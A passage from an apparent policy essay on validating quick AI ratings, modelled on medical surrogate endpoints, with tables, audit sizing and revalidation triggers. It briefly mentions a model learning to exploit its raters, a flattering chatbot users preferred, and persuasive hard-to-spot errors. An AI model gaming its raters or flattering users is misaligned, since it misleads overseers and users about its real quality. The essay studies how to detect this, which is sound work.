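A developer could grade a quick rating separately for each use, as regulators do with surrogate endpoints. The rating would count as validated if it had predicted gains in considered judgment across many past updates of the same kind, including recent ones left out of the analysis. It would count as reasonably likely to work if the developer had few past updates to learn from but paired verdicts on both versions showed no important shortfall. Otherwise it would count as untested.

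The grades need written criteria. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance* describes a meeting where experts complained that it was unclear how a surrogate moves from "reasonably likely" to "validated". They noted that the FDA has accepted a well-supported measure of kidney function only in some settings, while cancer researchers widely use progression-free survival despite its weak link to overall survival.

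How much evidence a developer needs depends on how much harm a misleading rating could do.

| Use of quick ratings | What happens if they mislead | Evidence needed first | Continuing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening prompts for closer review | Judges waste time or miss faults | Ratings predict considered judgment of single responses | Judge a random sample of the prompts that screening passed over |
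| Ranking versions for further testing | The developer drops a good version | Paired verdicts on several versions, with no large difference in how raters treat them | Send some low-ranked versions for review |
| Choosing a release | Users get a worse model | A gain above the surrogate threshold effect for that kind of update, and no important shortfall on the new version | Full considered review of a random share of releases |
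| Training at scale | The model learns to exploit the raters | Considered judgments on versions saved throughout a similar training run | Fresh judgments during training, especially of the highest-scoring responses |

Using quick ratings to rank versions requires less evidence than using them to decide on a release, because a later test can catch a bad version that ranks too high. Training on the ratings requires the most evidence because it can weaken the link between them and considered judgment.

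If a rating is only reasonably likely to work, the developer could still release a version provisionally. Considered review should begin before the release and have a fixed deadline. Until it ends, the developer could limit the new version to a small share of users and keep the old one ready. The developer should commit in advance to restoring the old version if the review finds an important shortfall or misses its deadline. Precision AQ found reasons for 37 withdrawn drug approvals, and in 27 percent of those cases no confirmatory trial had taken place. Considered review could easily go undone in the same way if missing the deadline had no consequence.

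Outside reviewers can make these commitments harder to evade. They should see the results for every version the developer tested, including rejected ones, and have their own judges redo some of the considered verdicts. They could also keep a public register like the FDA's *Project Confirm*, which lists cancer approvals as open, confirmed or withdrawn. Its *Ongoing* list also gives the required trial and original due date for open approvals.

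The grades, the deadlines, the public register and the way the table matches evidence to stakes are inferences from medicine. AI researchers have tried some of the measurements these proposals require. Landesberg and Narayan tested new versions for a shortfall, and Ye and Benton refreshed expert feedback during training, but both used AI models for the considered verdicts. Schultzberg tested a release rule on simulated updates and on news headlines. Trials that use human considered judgment to decide real releases would be much stronger evidence.

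### Why some releases need a random audit

A company that relies on ratings for release decisions stops collecting evidence that could show the ratings are unreliable. Under the release rule described earlier, only updates with middling rating changes go to considered review, so the company never learns how considered judges would have rated the updates it released on ratings alone.

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg points out that the remaining tests can look the same as before even after large gains have stopped bringing real improvements. The company can estimate the relationship from the updates in the middle, but has to assume it holds for larger gains. That assumption is weakest for models trained hard on ratings.

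Schultzberg's remedy is to run a full test on a random share of the updates that would have gone straight to release. The company could also test a random share of the updates it would have dropped. The choice has to be random because staff who pick updates that look doubtful will learn about doubtful updates, not about how well the rule usually performs. An outside reviewer could make the random draw so that the company can't exempt an important launch.

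Schultzberg does not say how many releases to audit, but the earlier customer-support example allows a rough estimate. Updates that the company releases on the automated test alone should raise the share of problems resolved by about 0.38 points on average. If the test stopped predicting anything, the average gain would fall to 0.05 points. Because updates vary and each audit contains random error, the company would need about 11 audits to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop. If the relationship between the test and problems resolved had only halved in strength, the company would need about 40.

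This company would release about 14 of its 100 updates a year without further testing. If it audited a quarter of those releases, it would need about three years to detect even a complete failure of the test. A company with few releases should therefore audit most of them at first. For quick ratings, 11 audits with 100 considered judgments each would cost about $95,000 at the *GDPval* wage rate.

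The company can hold back an audited version until the judges finish, or release it while they review it. Holding it back protects users, but releasing it immediately avoids delay and lets some users judge the advice in hindsight. Either way, the company has to keep the old version available for comparison.

### When to validate a rating again

Random audits detect gradual change, but after some changes the developer should validate a rating again before relying on it. The medical checklists cover whether the evidence for a surrogate comes from the same setting, because a surrogate's accuracy can depend on the setting. A review cited in the CONSORT-Surrogate checklist found that progression-free survival predicted overall survival better for some treatments, cancers and stages of disease than for others.

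People who know a subject may notice errors in answers that beginners rate highly, so a developer needs new paired verdicts when a new kind of user arrives. If a chatbot built for programmers becomes popular with patients, the paired verdicts need to cover patients' questions and come from judges who can assess medical advice.

**A new training method** is a reason to revalidate a rating, because a rating that worked for comparing finished models may fail as a training signal. When OpenAI added users' clicks as a reward for GPT-4o, for example, the change would have called for revalidating those clicks before using them in an A/B test. A longer training run or a new reward model should also prompt revalidation.

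A more capable model may give better answers, but its remaining errors may be harder to spot and its arguments more persuasive. The developer should check whether raters accept the new model's bad answers more often than the old one's, even if average quality has clearly risen.

Raters may reward different things after a developer switches between paid contractors and ordinary users, rewrites the contractors' instructions, or gives them an AI assistant. The developer can check for this by collecting ratings of the same responses under the old and new setups and comparing them.

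Revalidation can start with about 165 considered judgments, enough to detect a large shortfall like the one in the thumbs-up example. If the developer finds an important shortfall, it should stop using the rating for release decisions and training until it corrects the problem. If it finds none, the rating is reasonably likely to work in the new setting, and the developer can begin a new record of updates.

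A validation should eventually expire even if none of these changes occurs. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the FDA review its accepted surrogates every year and retire those that fail to predict outcomes. It notes that drug developers treat the FDA's published table of surrogates as a list of accepted measures, although the table doesn't show how strong the evidence for each one is. A company's staff could treat an internal list of approved metrics the same way.

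### Is considered review too slow?

The time expert review takes depends mostly on how many experts a developer can pay, so it can be done even when updates are released every few weeks. At the pace of the *GDPval* experts, the 720 judgments needed to detect a 5-point shortfall would take about 1,300 hours, which 50 experts working six hours a day could finish in five days. Their wages would total about $62,000, a small sum for a company with millions of users but a serious expense for a small developer.

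Developers can't collect hindsight judgments early. If users need six months to learn whether career advice was good, the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. The developer can still use those judgments to check whether ratings predicted hindsight for that kind of update, which can improve later decisions. For the current release, the developer has to rely on expert review and keep the release provisional.

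### Would competitors gain by skipping it?

A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, particularly if users keep preferring a flattering chatbot, as they did for three weeks in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

Drug companies have the same temptation, but the FDA's requirements apply to all of them. According to Precision AQ, manufacturers withdrew their drugs voluntarily in 92 percent of cases after the FDA recommended it, but they knew the FDA could force them to. A company can still gain time by objecting. The contested withdrawal of Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, took 30 months, while that of the cancer drug Pepaxto took seven months under the FDA's new powers.

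Buyers can also demand evidence. After the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab based on a disputed surrogate, Medicare limited coverage of that class of drugs to patients in studies that would collect evidence of benefit. A hospital or government department could similarly require considered review before it buys an AI system.

Publishing bad results may also help. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports that use of some cancer drugs fell after confirmatory trials failed, even though doctors could still prescribe them. But doctors, unlike most chatbot users, have a professional duty to follow such results. Without a common rule or demanding customers, the objection is strong. Auditing only a share of releases reduces the burden of being careful but doesn't remove it.

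### What if people can't judge the work?

Some AI work may be too hard for people to judge even with plenty of time. Quick ratings and considered judgment can then agree perfectly while both are wrong, and comparing them on more cases won't reveal the error. Medicine offers little guidance here because researchers can count deaths without understanding how a drug works.

Planted errors can help developers find where judges stop being reliable. If judges find 90 percent of the planted errors in short programs but only 30 percent in a large software system, developers could use the judges' verdicts to validate ratings of short programs, but not of the whole system. Planted errors may be easier to find than the errors a capable model makes, so a high detection rate is weaker evidence that judges are reliable than a low rate is that they are unreliable.

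Developers can often choose an endpoint that people can check without understanding all the work. Engineers can see whether a new material survives a stress test even if they couldn't have designed the material, and a program can check each step of a formal proof. These checks cover only what they measure, so a material that passes may still be poisonous, and a valid proof may be of the wrong theorem.

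When no such check exists, as with a long-term plan whose effects nobody can yet observe, the developer cannot validate a rating against the true endpoint. The developer can still record what raters prefer, but should not present their approval as evidence that the plan is good. It could ask the model for a simpler plan that experts can follow, or carry out the plan in small, reversible steps and judge the result of each before continuing.
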